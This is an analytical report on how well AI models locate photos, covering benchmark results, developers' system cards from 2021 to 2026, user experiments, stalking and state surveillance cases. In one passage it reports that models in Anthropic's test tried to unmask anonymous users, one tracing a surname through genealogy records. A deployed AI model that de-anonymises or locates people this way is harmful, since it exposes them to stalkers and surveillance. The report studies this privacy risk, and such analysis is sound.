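GPT-5.5's lead is largest at 25 km and shrinks to a couple of percentage points at 750 km. The two papers use different short thresholds, but GPT-5.5 placed 19.2% of photos within 500 metres, almost as many as Pinpoint placed within 1 km (20.5%). The comparison is not quite equal because Jiang and colleagues gave all their models access to a map service that converts place names into coordinates.

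Specialised systems are also improving. *X Marks the Spot* (2026) presents a system that generates coordinates by diffusion, the technique behind many image generators. After long training on 44 million Flickr photos, the system placed more IM2GPS3k photos within 1 km and within 25 km of their true locations than any non-generative system in the paper's comparison. GPT-5.5's lead over Pinpoint therefore doesn't show that it beats every specialised system.

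Specialised systems also do well on ordinary roads. A version of Pinpoint trained partly on street views placed 35.6% of images within 25 km on the street-view collection from which Grainge, Waheed and colleagues drew their 500 scenes. GPT-4.1 placed 11.6% of its sample within 100 km. Training on similar pictures clearly helps, though newer general models may have closed the gap.

Some specialised systems are themselves built on general-purpose models. Pinpoint does not use a chatbot, but its image encoder is SigLIP 2, a general-purpose model used unchanged. When Chuzhoy and colleagues substituted the older CLIP encoder, the median error on another Flickr test set, YFCC4k, rose from 84.9 km to 195.3 km. *GeoMetric* (2026) builds on an open general-purpose model with 8 billion parameters, and notes that two of its strongest rivals use GPT-4V and Qwen3-VL-Plus. Progress in general-purpose vision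 models thus improves specialised systems even without other changes to their design.

The older test sets may also overstate the accuracy of specialised systems. Many of these systems look up similar photos in a Flickr collection, and the test photos come from Flickr too. In *GeoSearch*, Le-Duc, Nguyen-Son and Dao (2026) replaced the reference photos with street views from another website. The share of photos that GeoRanker placed within 1 km of their true location fell from 18.8% to 10.1% on IM2GPS3k, and from 32.9% to 5.2% on YFCC4k. Some of the drop may be because street views are a poor match for indoor scenes and holiday photos. But the fall of five-sixths on YFCC4k suggests that the system had often been finding pictures closely related to the test photo, perhaps taken by the same photographer on the same day.

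Web search can similarly distort results by finding the test photo's own web page. When Le-Duc and colleagues added Google Lens and a Gemini model, the share of IM2GPS3k photos located within 1 km rose to 23.6%, but Google Lens may sometimes have found those pages. GeoSeer advertises 67% within 1 km on the same photos, far above any published research result, yet general-purpose models took the top places in Bellingcat's test on unpublished photos.

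### How far recall explains the scores

Chatbots could have memorised the test photos, even though they do not look them up in a fixed collection. Chuzhoy and colleagues think IM2GPS3k and YFCC4k, both from 2017, are probably in the training data of large models. *LocationAgent* (2026) raises the same concern about public benchmarks in general. It also applies to Anthropic's 6,000 photos, which come from YFCC100M. That dataset has been public for years, and OpenAI trained CLIP on part of it.

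Anthropic therefore repeated its test with photos from after the models' knowledge cutoff, the date at which their training data end, and reports a similar distribution of results. The company gives no scores for this check, so accuracy may have dropped slightly, but a model that relied on remembering the test photos should have done much worse.

Bellingcat's unpublished photos are a stricter control than photos that are only new to a dataset, since those may be old pictures uploaded late. Di Gisi, Fenza and colleagues take the same precaution with nine models in *Benchmarking Multimodal LLMs on Closed-World Image Geolocation*. Liu, Deng and colleagues built their own dataset for *Mission*, partly to avoid leakage, and found that earlier general models had some ability but were often inaccurate. The strong results on new photos in 2026 therefore reflect real improvement, not just models having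 been trained on the old test sets.

Comparisons between test sets are more mixed. GPT-5.5 placed 56.5% of the old Flickr photos within 25 km, but only 39.4% of a newly assembled set of street images from places where users of the app Foursquare had checked in. Gemini 3 Flash did better on the new set, placing 54.7% within 25 km, compared with 51.2% of the Flickr photos. GPT-5.5's higher score on the Flickr photos could be due to memorisation. Jiang and colleagues suggest instead that many Flickr photos show indoor scenes, which favour large models with broad knowledge. Their data cannot distinguish between these explanations, but the comparison is a reason to treat scores on the old photos with caution.

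A more direct check would be to ask a model for the answer without giving it the evidence. Anthropic did this in a separate test, in which models located Twitter users from their posts. Given only the pseudonyms of 185 users from the dataset, no model did better than always guessing New York City, so the models had apparently not memorised the dataset. That result applies to the tweets; the nearest equivalent for photos is Locatelli and colleagues' finding that memorised captions did not explain why text-trained models hold more location information.

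Like the search for duplicates in CLIP's training data, these controls cannot rule out recall of places, as opposed to individual photos. Whether this counts as memorisation is partly a matter of definition, since a human guide who recognises a square in Prague is also remembering it. The distinction hardly matters for privacy, because a new photo of the square still reveals its location. It matters more for understanding the ability, because a model that only recognised much-photographed places would fail on an ordinary back road. The weak street-scene results of 2025 suggest that models then relied heavily on recognition. The Stags Head mistakes look more like faulty inference from a name to the wrong pub.

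Anthropic's scores did not involve web search, which does not consistently help. In tests by Qian and colleagues, search raised scores on detailed street-level scenes by 6.5% on average but lowered GPT-4o's score for choosing the right country from four options by 13.2%. When a picture contains little to search for, the results can apparently mislead a model that would have guessed correctly.

### A newer model that did worse

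Bellingcat's earlier rounds show that the ability can also decline. In June 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini-high came first on 25 of the group's holiday photos. Two months later, Bellingcat retested 24 models on 20 of those photos, leaving out five it had since published. According to GIJN, which republished the results, the new GPT-5 did considerably worse than o4-mini-high, even in its slower "Thinking" mode. Shown a city street with skyscrapers, o4-mini-high identified the street, while GPT-5 Thinking named the wrong country. Most older models had placed a beach in the Dutch town of Noordwijk in the right country but the wrong town, while GPT-5 Thinking and GPT-5 Pro placed it in France. Google's AI Mode came first overall and was the only system to name Noordwijk.

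Twenty photos are too few to measure how far accuracy fell. Qian and colleagues used 810 images and found that GPT-5 and o3 performed similarly when both were set to reason at length. The version of GPT-5 that ChatGPT users received may have lost more accuracy than the underlying model, perhaps because it answered faster. OpenAI also changed several things at once, so an outside test cannot isolate the cause.

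A fall like this is to be expected in an ability that nobody is deliberately developing. A developer that chooses a new model for its coding, speed and cost will not notice that it has become worse at recognising beaches. English-only data late in training weakened landmark recognition in this way. Large gains can also happen without anyone aiming for them. Fourteen months after GPT-5's poor showing, Bellingcat found that the current generation of models had improved markedly.

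A fall in score could also be deliberate, however, if the developer trained its model to avoid locating people. In either case, a weak score for one version does not reliably predict the next version's score, so a company that took it as a reason not to worry would have to repeat the test at every release.

### Causes, hidden training and misuse

A benchmark score doesn't directly show where an ability came from. A model that learned geography from captions and one trained on millions of geotagged photos could both have a median error of 37 km. Deliberate training might make a model unusually good at Street View images, but the published results are mixed. Gemini 2.5 Pro did very well on panoramas from large cities, while GPT-4.1 did poorly on roads from around the world, and the two tests used different pictures. The scores also can't show what caused the jump from Opus 5 to the Mythos models.

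The scores also don't directly measure danger. Anthropic removed the photos that were impossible to locate, so accuracy would be lower across all the photos a person posts. A guess within 1 km also leaves an area of about 3 square kilometres, which in a city can contain thousands of homes.

Someone looking for a particular person can use several photos and make several guesses. If a model had a 23.7% chance of placing each photo within 1 km, and the results were independent, at least one of ten guesses would be that close 93% of the time (1 − 0.763¹⁰). Photos from one person's life are not independent, so the real figure could be quite different. The searcher may also know where the person works, and can look up a shop name or compare a view with Street View. But the searcher, unlike a tester, has no list of correct answers, and even the best models in Bellingcat's 2025 test sometimes named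 the wrong place with confidence.

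## What developers tested and published, 2021 to 2026

Outside researchers produced most of the accuracy figures for 2024 and 2025, but the developers had the models first and could have measured them before release. Developers reported what they chose to test in research papers and in system cards, which describe a model's safety tests and known risks. OpenAI's documents cover the longest period. The company measured geolocation in 2021, named it as a privacy risk in 2023, and left it out of the o3 system card in 2025.

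### CLIP, 2021

Radford and colleagues noticed that CLIP could geolocate photos and was learning to read text in pictures before they looked for ways to measure either ability. They tested reading on five existing datasets. For geolocation, they built a new benchmark, Country211, and because nobody else had results on it, they also tested CLIP on the photos that the Im2GPS researchers had used in 2008.

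That older test scores guesses by their distance from the true location, but CLIP does not produce coordinates. The team therefore used CLIP to search a million reference images with known coordinates for the one most similar to each test photo, and used that image's coordinates as the guess. The table shows the share of photos that each system placed within a given distance of the true location. All the systems except CLIP were built for geolocation.

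| System | 1 km | 25 km | 200 km | 750 km | 2,500 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISNs (2018) | 16.9% | 43.0% | 51.9% | 66.7% | 80.2% |
| CPlaNet (2018) | 16.5% | 37.1% | 46.4% | 62.0% | 78.5% |
| Deep-Ret+ (2017) | 14.4% | 33.3% | 47.7% | 61.6% | 73.4% |
| CLIP | 13.9% | 32.9% | 43.0% | 62.0% | 79.3% |
| PlaNet (2016) | 8.4% | 24.5% | 37.6% | 53.6% | 71.3% |

CLIP beat PlaNet at every distance and was three points behind the best system at 1 km. Radford and colleagues concluded that it performed about as well as several specialised systems but was not competitive with the state of the art. They noted that this was not a zero-shot result, since the coordinates came from the reference images. A determined user could probably have done better with CLIP by searching more reference images. The method cannot place a photo within 1 km of its true location unless a reference image was taken that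 close, and earlier systems had searched far more than a million images.

CLIP's geolocation results already included distances in 2021. They appeared deep in the paper's appendices, although the abstract lists geolocation among the tasks the team tested.

The paper also has a section on surveillance. Radford and colleagues had just named geolocation as one of the abilities that could be used for surveillance, but they tested two others here. One test used 515 stills from 12 surveillance video sequences. CLIP chose the right description from at least six options 91.8% of the time. When the researchers added a description that was nearly right, such as a car park with a red car instead of a white one, accuracy fell to 51.1%. On small details, such as whether a person was standing in a corner, CLIP did little better than chance. In the other test, recognising celebrities, CLIP picked the right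 name from 100 options 59.2% of the time and from 1,000 options 43.3%.

Radford and colleagues at OpenAI judged that CLIP had little appeal for common surveillance tasks such as face recognition, because better tools already existed. Geolocation belonged in the paper's surveillance section at least as much, since CLIP was already close to some of the specialised systems. They also predicted that models would need fewer and fewer pictures of a person to connect a face with a name, and said that this would matter a great deal for society. They could have made the same prediction about streets and neighbourhoods, but did not. OpenAI had measured CLIP's geolocation ability without considering how it could affect people who did not want to be found.

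### GPT-4V, 2023

GPT-4V was the version of GPT-4 that let users ask questions about pictures. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) gives geolocation its own entry under privacy, beside tests of whether the model would identify people. OpenAI says it used public datasets to measure "broad geolocation", such as naming the city. It cites a set of 50,000 GeoGuessr images and VIGOR, a research dataset for matching street-level pictures with aerial ones.

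The card gives no geolocation score, though OpenAI reports that the model refused more than 98% of requests to identify people. The format of the geolocation test is unclear. OpenAI's "performance accuracy" tests ask the model to pick the right answer from five options. OpenAI applies that label to its tests on identifying people and on solving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, but not to the geolocation test. If the geolocation test did use five options, guessing would score 20%, and a model offered Lima, Oslo, Nairobi, Osaka and Perth could often succeed by recognising the continent.

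OpenAI acknowledges that geolocation raises privacy concerns and could reveal the whereabouts of people who do not want to be located. It says that "in most cases" the model does not narrow a photo's location beyond the city, so people are less likely to find a precise location "via the model alone".

The test described in the card could not have established this, because a model that can identify only the city scores the same on a city-level question as one that can identify the street. Establishing it would require asking for the street and measuring how often the model fails. OpenAI may have done that, and VIGOR could have supported a finer test, but the card reports no such result. "In most cases" also allows many exceptions. The same sentence would have been true of the 2021 lookup method, which placed about one photo in seven within 1 km.

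"Via the model alone" is a weak reassurance too, because people who are looking for someone rarely limit themselves to one tool.

OpenAI had some chance to see how people would use photo geolocation. It gave more than a thousand early users access to the model for three months and sampled their prompts from July and August 2023. A fifth of the sampled prompts asked for general explanations or descriptions, and OpenAI's examples of these include the question "where". OpenAI used the data to study person identification, medical advice and CAPTCHAs. The outside experts it hired to probe the model reported on six areas, including medical advice, disinformation and hateful content, but not location privacy.

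OpenAI trained GPT-4V to refuse requests for illicit advice. It also trained the model to refuse to identify people in images, guess traits such as their age or race, or draw "ungrounded inferences" about them, meaning conclusions that neither the picture nor the prompt supports. The rule against ungrounded inferences doesn't cover geolocation based on evidence in the picture, such as a town's name on a bus.

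In July 2026, Alan Ritter, a Georgia Tech computer scientist who worked on GeoRC, criticised OpenAI's position. He told the university that OpenAI had said geolocation "wasn't a concern" and had claimed that the model could do little more than recognise a city or a famous monument. His summary goes further than the card, which names the concern and does not mention monuments. It is a fairer account of what OpenAI did, since the card describes no measure against locating people.

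Ritter's other claim, that the models were much better than OpenAI had suggested, may be true for some kinds of photos and not others. In the 25-model comparison, GPT-4 Turbo, a slightly later model from the same family, placed 60% of photos resembling social media posts within 1 km. General-purpose models did far worse on street scenes. OpenAI had tested GPT-4V on street-level images, so its statement about cities may have been accurate for those but badly wrong for the pictures people post of restaurants and holidays.

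### o3 and o4-mini, 2025

OpenAI (2025) published the system card for o3 and o4-mini on 16 April 2025, the day it released the models. The news site TechCrunch correctly reported that the card did not mention geolocation. The word does not appear among the risks, tests or safeguards.

The omission is odd because, in the card's first paragraph, OpenAI explains that the models can crop and transform images, search the web and run code while they reason, all of which help with geolocation. In its launch post, *Thinking with images*, OpenAI adds that they can zoom in, rotate images and draw conclusions even from imperfect photos. OpenAI also presented the ability to customers in a launch demonstration. According to the technology site BGR, it gave o3 a photo taken through a window and asked which films had been shot there. To answer, o3 first had to work out where the window was.

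The card does contain several tests on images. OpenAI measured whether the models refused sexual and self-harm requests that combined pictures with text. It also repeated two kinds of test from 2023, on identifying people and on ungrounded inferences. o3 scored 95% on attempts to trick it into identifying someone, compared with 77% for the earlier o1. Outside testers also held conversations that included images and judged which of several models had given the least safe answer. OpenAI published only an overall ranking from that exercise, so readers of the card can't tell whether any tester complained about a model locating a photo.

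The most intensive testing took place under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for identifying severe risks before release. It then tracked three categories of risk: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. For cybersecurity, OpenAI gave the models more than 100 hacking challenges and ran each 16 times. For biological risk, testers spent about a thousand hours trying to get dangerous answers, and OpenAI used the 309 conversations they flagged to check an automatic monitor.

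OpenAI could have tested geolocation the way it ran one of its cybersecurity tests. In that test, the models had to break into a simulated online shop, first with only a goal, then with a rough plan, and finally with part of the solution already written. Both o3 and o4-mini failed at the first two stages but often succeeded at the third, which showed how much help they needed. A geolocation test could have started with a photo alone and then added cropping, web search and a second picture from the same person.

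OpenAI also warned that its results were lower bounds, since better prompts, longer runs or further training might bring out more ability. That warning applied to the risks it had measured, and the card gives no bound for geolocation.

By then, published research had shown that the ability was strong. Five months earlier, Mendes, Chen and colleagues, including Ritter and Hays, had reported in *Granular Privacy Control for Geolocation with Vision Language Models* (2024) that both open and proprietary models were very good at identifying where images were taken, and had called this a privacy risk. In February 2025, *Evaluating Precise Geolocation Inference Capabilities* had tested how precisely general-purpose models could locate everyday street images.

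### Risk categories in 2026

OpenAI's later documents follow a similar pattern. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, opens with the seven points that OpenAI considers most important for the model's safety. They cover hacking ability, resistance to manipulation by users, the model's alignment, monitoring for misbehaviour, how far its written reasoning can be monitored, its conduct in browsers and workplaces, and high-risk conversations. None of the seven is about privacy or location. The section on vision reports whether the model responds safely to disallowed requests that combine text and images. Such a test would include a request to locate a photo only if OpenAI's policies disallowed it.

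Anthropic's equivalent of the Preparedness Framework is its Responsible Scaling Policy. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May, the evaluations under that policy cover chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, and high-stakes misalignment, where a model acts against its developer's intentions with serious consequences. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, published a month later, again puts evaluations under the policy first.

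Each of these categories describes a way one model could contribute to a disaster, and a company can set a threshold for it. When a model crosses the threshold, the company has to add safeguards or delay the release. A stalker who finds one person's house does terrible harm, but it does not grow into the kind of disaster the thresholds describe.

### Anthropic's tests of intelligence targeting

In September 2026, Anthropic published the test on 6,000 Flickr photos in which its best models had a lower median error than top GeoGuessr players. It gave a new reason for running the test. Anthropic observed that cybersecurity and biological risk were among the best-studied kinds of AI misuse, while most modern conflict uses more conventional means. Militaries describe an attack as a chain of steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Anthropic tested models on the first two steps and on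 the software engineering behind small armed drones.

For the "find" step, models received simulated social media posts from two invented protest movements and had to identify which accounts belonged to the same person. A typical case contained about 37,000 words, which would take an analyst around two and a half hours just to read. Mythos Preview finished in about 11 minutes. For the "fix" step, Anthropic tested text as well as photos. Models read a week of real tweets from each of 1,697 anonymised users and estimated where the person lived. The median error ranged from 20 to 31 km, and at least one model came within 1 km for 135 users. Most of those users had mentioned a campus building, a named venue or a street.

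Anthropic argues that cost protects most people from this kind of targeting more than secrecy does. The information is often already public or for sale, but combining it used to require scarce, expensive analysts. This describes the risk better than OpenAI's remark about the model alone. On this view, a guess at the right city is already dangerous if it makes the rest of the search easy, and a photo reveals more when the same model can also read the person's posts. In the text test, models regularly tried to identify the anonymous users in order to locate them. In one case, two models took a surname from a memorial post and searched genealogy records. They found the family's metropolitan area but placed the user roughly 90 km from home.

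The tests came alongside an Anthropic report on real misuse of its models for surveillance and weapons development, so they were partly a response to events. They also came after the release of at least one of the models, Sonnet 5, whose system card Anthropic had published ten weeks earlier. Anthropic set no geolocation score at which it would hold a model back, and the new automatic filters it describes in detail block requests about weapons development, not requests to locate a photo. Anthropic also did not directly measure uplift, which is how much more a person can achieve with the model than without it.

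One developer treated geolocation as a dangerous capability by linking it to war and espionage, which its safety researchers already took seriously. It published how far its model's guesses were from the true locations. The tests did not cover use by stalkers or abusive former partners, who had been the obvious concern since at least 2023.

### Why the ability received little weight

The developers have not explained their priorities in detail, so readers have to infer the reasons from what the developers published. Several reasons are plausible, and they explain different parts of the record.

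Coarse testing can explain why OpenAI thought in 2023 that the model could mostly locate photos only to the city, but not why OpenAI tested so coarsely. In 2021, when geolocation was a benchmark for comparing CLIP with other systems, OpenAI had used a test with a 1 km threshold. By 2023 it was treating geolocation as a privacy risk, and the published description became vaguer. The coarse test looks more like a result of geolocation being a low priority than the reason it was one.

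Another possibility is weak elicitation, meaning that testers didn't use the prompts, tools and effort needed to bring out a model's best performance. There is good evidence that elicitation matters here. Liu and colleagues built a system called ETHAN that makes a general-purpose model reason step by step about a photo. It placed 28.7% of photos within 1 km and won 85.4% of its GeoGuessr games. Yang, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models Respect Contextual Integrity in Location Disclosure?*, write that newer reasoning models locate photos even more precisely, often to street level. A tester who asked GPT-4V for a quick answer in 2023 could easily have underestimated its ability to locate photos.

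Long reasoning and image tools were not essential, however. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT is now a potent tool for finding the locations of photos* relays TechCrunch's finding that GPT-4o, an older model that could not reason with images, gave the same correct answer as o3 more often than not. GPT-4 Turbo also reached its 60% without long reasoning or image tools. Ordinary prompts on ordinary social media photos would have revealed most of the problem. Weak elicitation also doesn't explain why the o3 card has no score, since it would have produced a low one.

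The attention to faces explains more, because from the CLIP paper onwards OpenAI treated privacy in images mainly as a question of who is in the picture. There were sound reasons for this. Laws govern the analysis of faces, as OpenAI noted in 2023, face recognition had a long record of bias, and a rule against naming people is fairly easy to write and test. But such a rule protects only people the user doesn't already know. A stalker usually knows who is in the photo and wants to know where that person is, which a model can answer without identifying anyone. A score of 95% on refusing to identify people therefore does not measure this danger.

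The risk frameworks probably explain why geolocation never became a condition of release. They don't explain as well why the o3 card omits it entirely, because OpenAI could have included it with the many other tests it reported there outside its three tracked categories, such as those for invented facts, stereotypes, and whether the model treated users differently based on their names.

The remaining view is that knowing places is simply a useful part of knowing the world. OpenAI wrote openly in 2023 that high geolocation scores demonstrate world knowledge and can help people search for an item or place. The window demonstration of 2025 reflects the same attitude. A company that sees an ability as a selling point may still notice its risks, but its staff have less reason to look for them. PetaPixel's *When AI Can Geolocate a Photo* (2025) describes a similar first reaction among the public,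 who thought the skill harmless until they considered stalking.

Developers seem to have neglected geolocation mostly because they focused on faces and saw geolocation as useful knowledge. The frameworks then made it easy for the neglect to continue, because they directed the most thorough testing elsewhere. Coarse tests and weak elicitation mattered mainly because they contributed to the mistaken reassurance of 2023. Internal documents could change this ranking of causes.

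### The case for the developers

In a statement quoted in PetaPixel's *ChatGPT Is Scary Good at Guessing the Location of a Photo* (2025), OpenAI said that visual reasoning made its models more helpful for accessibility, research and finding locations in emergencies. It said it had trained them to refuse requests for private or sensitive information, added safeguards against identifying private individuals, and acted against abuse.

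A stronger defence would be that geolocation is hard to separate from description. By September 2023, 16,000 blind and partially sighted people were testing a tool built on GPT-4V and requesting an average of 25,000 image descriptions a day. A description of a street is much less useful to them if it omits the text of the street sign, but that text gives away the location. Developers could also argue that testing time is limited, and that a mistake about biological weapons could kill a great many people, while skilled amateurs were locating photos long before chatbots could. There were also some safeguards in practice, since o3 often refused to give coordinates in the 25-model comparison.

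Much of this is a good reason not to simply block the ability, but it is a weaker reason not to measure it. A developer can publish a median error without changing what the model does, and needs that figure to decide whether the benefits outweigh the risks. The comparison with skilled amateurs also weakens the developers' argument, because few people know a championship-level GeoGuessr player, whereas by 2025 anyone could ask a chatbot to locate a photo. Human guessers in *Evaluating Precise Geolocation Inference Capabilities* were wrong by 5,633 km on average.

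Limited resources are a better reason for running a small test than for running none. OpenAI's staff could have tested geolocation in an afternoon with a few hundred of their own unpublished photos. They had already used pictures of employees to test whether GPT-4V identified private individuals.

### Missed or underweighted

OpenAI's documents show that it knew about the ability and saw that it could do harm, so "underweighted" describes what it did better than "missed". Its researchers noticed the ability and connected it with surveillance in 2021, the company described the danger to individuals in 2023, and its launch material for o3 depended on the model recognising a place.

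OpenAI may still not have known how precise the models had become. If nobody there had measured distances since CLIP, the company could have believed in April 2025 that its models could usually identify only the city. A system card reports only what a company chooses to include, so OpenAI may instead have tested o3 thoroughly and decided not to publish the results. In that case, it gave the risk little weight in what it told the public, who had no way to judge the danger of posting a photo.

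There is less evidence about Anthropic before September 2026. The risk areas in its policy suggest that geolocation was not a priority, but Anthropic has no equivalent of the 2023 statement in which OpenAI named the danger and then played it down.

OpenAI could have repeated the test for GPT-4V and o3 with little effort. The Im2GPS photos it used for CLIP were still available in 2023 and 2025, and a chatbot can write down coordinates without a million reference images. Each model's card could then have included the same five measures as the 2021 paper, and readers could have compared the share of photos located within 1 km across models.

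## How users found the ability and what it is used for

OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025. The model could crop and enlarge images as it reasoned, and its system card did not mention geolocation. By the next day, users of X had made a game of having it guess where photos were taken. In a post reproduced by The Statesman, the business professor Ethan Mollick described deleting the location data from a photo and typing "geoguess this". He called the results "very freaky". According to Willison, anyone on ChatGPT's $20-a-month plan could do the same.

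When TechCrunch asked about the privacy risk, OpenAI said it had trained its models to refuse requests for private or sensitive information. PetaPixel was quoting that reply by 18 April. It also cited Kelsey Piper, a writer at Vox, who pointed out that this leaves a gap, because a stalker can get everything they need from a photo that contains nothing private or sensitive. In her example, o3 correctly guessed where a holiday photo of sand, waves and a cloudy sky was taken.

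### What ordinary users learned

Users tried kinds of pictures that benchmarks rarely include. TechRadar's *You can't hide from ChatGPT* describes a reporter's attempts with o3. The model identified a beach in Cape Verde in 24 seconds, but the reporter then noticed that the file name revealed part of the answer and switched to screenshots. o3 spent several minutes on a picture of a bookshop without finding it, and placed a resort in Antigua on the wrong side of the island.

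The reporter also uploaded two versions of a selfie. o3 could only place the version with a blurred background in midtown Manhattan, but it gave the exact street address for the sharp version in 56 seconds, citing a restaurant's sign and the building across the road. One pair of pictures is weak evidence, but it suggests that a stranger might learn a person's location from the background of a selfie.

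Some of the apparent successes relied on information outside the picture. Willison found that he had to turn off ChatGPT's memory, because o3 would otherwise use his earlier conversations. This mainly inflates results when people test their own photos, since a stalker's chat history contains little about where someone else is. A revealing file name can also help a stranger, because it can stay with a photo when they download it.

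*Highlights From The Comments On AI Geoguessr*, an Astral Codex Ten post that compared many readers' results, concluded that o3 did best in places where tourists take a lot of pictures. The model had located a trekking trail in Nepal, but not the blogger's house in Michigan or a reader's streets in Siberia. The Nepal photo showed a flag planted between rocks, and o3 placed it just north-east of the village of Gorak Shep, give or take 8 km. A reader pointed out that Everest Base Camp is about 3.3 km from the village in that direction. o3 may have relied partly on where people who take such pictures tend to go, as would be expected of a model that has learned how often places appear in captions. If so, people's holiday photos were easier to locate in 2025 than photos of their homes.

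Viral posts are a poor guide to accuracy because people are more likely to share a startling success than a miss. News reports that include failures give a better picture. In a test described in heise online's *ChatGPT can now localize image locations much more precisely*, ChatGPT zoomed in on one photo for about a minute and a half and then apparently gave the wrong location.

### The ability was older than the attention

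In TechCrunch's test, GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May 2024, gave the same correct answer as o3 more often than not. According to heise online, earlier models could also locate photos, although o3 examined details more closely and used them in web searches. Much of the ability had therefore been available for almost a year when the public noticed it in April 2025.

Researchers had noticed the ability earlier. In August 2024, *Image-Based Geolocation Using Large Vision-Language Models* compared general-purpose models with older geolocation systems and warned that people could misuse them. Chatbots had only recently become good at the task. In an early test published by GIJN, Microsoft's Bing needed extra prompting to recognise a square in Edmonton with a distinctive glass pyramid. Google's Bard could not place its photo without hints.

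One plausible reason for the delay is that o3 displayed its reasoning. Users could watch it crop a picture and weigh clues such as light bulbs and bus stops, which made the guesses entertaining to share. GPT-4o's correct answers looked like ordinary chatbot replies. A developer that relies on users to discover what its models can do may therefore learn about an ability long after it appears, especially if the ability isn't entertaining to watch.

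### Benefits

The best evidence of a benefit comes from investigators, who must check where a picture was taken before relying on it. Bellingcat began testing chatbots in June 2025, about when chatbots started to rival reverse image search. Postma and Ramalho report that, under specific conditions, the best current models can narrow down a location faster than a person. Bellingcat is also developing its own tools to help AI agents with geolocation, and says preliminary tests are promising. These are still trials. A documented benefit would be a published investigation in which a chatbot found a place that the investigators then confirmed.

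There is good evidence that blind users use image descriptions, but less evidence that they need geolocation. OpenAI's count of requests to the GPT-4V tool does not show how many concerned a location. A blind person in the street can usually get their position from a phone, and is more likely to need the name on a shopfront or the number on a bus. A model also needs to read signs and recognise buildings to locate a photo, so blind users benefit more from these skills than from geolocation itself.

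OpenAI mentioned emergency response as a use in its April 2025 statement but gave no example. The use is most plausible when the picture does not come directly from the person in danger, as when someone reposts a photo of a flooded house without its coordinates. A caller with a working phone can often share a more accurate position than a model could infer, and an error of even a few hundred metres could delay a rescue.

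Police have a clear use for photo geolocation, but the documented example is a specialised product. Cox (2026), in *Cops Can Use AI to Pinpoint Your Home with Just One Photo*, reports that Raven, formerly GeoSpy, can now identify the house a photo was taken in. General-purpose chatbots are usually far less precise. Whether police use is a benefit depends on whom they are looking for and what legal limits they face.

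### Stalking and exposure

The fear of stalking is reasonable. PetaPixel points out that streamers, influencers and celebrities had trouble with stalkers before AI tools were common. Chatbots make it easier for a stalker to work out where a photo was taken. TechRadar adds that employers and the authorities might also want to know where someone has been. So far, most public examples are demonstrations in which people located their own photos. These show that a stranger could do the same, but not how often strangers try.

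A stalking case in Florida involved ChatGPT, but the chatbot did not locate anyone. *Man Flagged by ChatGPT Pleads Guilty in Stalking Case* (Colton, 2026) covers the guilty plea, and *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026) gives the details. In March 2026, a 25-year-old man repeatedly told ChatGPT that he planned to kill his former girlfriend. He listed her hobbies and the places she often went, and described waiting for her in the car park of a sports facility. OpenAI's systems flagged the conversations, and the company reported him to the FBI. He later received eight years of probation, with an electronic monitor for two of them.

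Nothing in these accounts suggests that he asked ChatGPT to work out where she was. He apparently knew her routine already, as former partners often do. OpenAI caught him because he wrote down what he intended to do. A stalker who uploads a photo of a café terrace and asks where it is doesn't reveal any such intention, so the request looks the same as one from somebody planning a holiday.

### State surveillance

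State surveillance is the best-documented harm from general-purpose models, but most of the evidence concerns text. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations the company found on its platform and shut down. In one, an operator aligned with the Chinese government used Claude to track and recruit Uyghurs in Syria. The operator had collected messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels, and used Claude to build profiles of people under financial or family pressure. Anthropic says Claude also helped the operator "geolocate specific individuals".

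This case is the closest to photo geolocation among Anthropic's surveillance cases, but Anthropic does not say that the operator worked from photos, and the locations could equally have come from a mass of chat messages. In another case, a commercial surveillance vendor gave Claude batches of about 25 social media posts and had it estimate each author's location, demographic group and political leanings. Anthropic banned that account while the project was a pilot. An Iran-linked operator compiled a list of US naval personnel from public military photographs, but took the names from the captions.

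Governments often have better ways to locate people than photos. In Mali, a consultant working with the state intelligence service used Claude to build a system that monitors roughly 25 million SIM cards across all three national mobile networks. A government with that access has little reason to locate people from photos. Photo geolocation should matter more to governments when their targets live abroad and don't use the domestic phone network.

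None of the surveillance cases involved Anthropic's Mythos models, which had the lowest errors in the company's photo test. In Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026), Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, says that AI is making state surveillance cheaper and more efficient rather than changing whom governments target.

### Why misuse leaves few records

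The small number of confirmed cases is weak evidence that misuse is rare. A victim who finds a stalker at the door may never learn that a chatbot identified the street from a photo. Police need to prove that the stalker came, and have less reason to establish how the stalker got the address. If the stalker used one company's chatbot and then another's street-level imagery, such as Street View, neither company sees the whole search.

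Anthropic can investigate only what happens on its own platform. It says it chose its published cases because they were notable or new, so they do not show how common each kind of misuse is. Even in those cases, it often could not follow the whole operation. The operator targeting Uyghurs collected the messages on separate infrastructure, and the Malian platform kept running on local models after Anthropic banned the consultant. Klein told Axios that some operators switch to open models when Anthropic's safeguards get in their way. When people run open-weight models on their own computers, no developer has records of what they do.

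Successful uses may go unrecorded. Someone who checks a rental listing by asking where the photo was taken has no reason to tell anyone. Counting published examples therefore cannot show how large the benefits or harms are. The harms are probably harder to count because the people responsible want to hide them.

### How much expert labour used to protect people

Anthropic's case for taking the ability seriously rests on its view that the cost of analysts' labour has protected people more than secrecy has, rather than on a count of incidents. If models make that labour cheap, Anthropic argues, individuals and small groups could attempt searches that were previously beyond them, and governments and other large organisations could use data they had collected but never had the staff to examine.

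The documented cases provide more evidence that AI saves labour for organisations already watching people than that it helps private individuals find someone they previously couldn't. Anthropic describes a Chinese religious affairs unit that once had many teams of analysts and now has a single office, which uses an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month.

Bellingcat's results show that even the best models often miss the exact spot, so Postma and Ramalho conclude that people are still necessary for reliable geolocation. If experts have to check every answer, the models may not save much work.

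A simple calculation shows when it would be. Suppose that an analyst needs h minutes to locate a photo from scratch, that checking a model's suggestion takes k minutes, and that a share p of the suggestions are right. If any one of a person's photos will do, the analyst can check suggestions until one proves correct, which takes k/p minutes on average. The model saves time when

k / p < h

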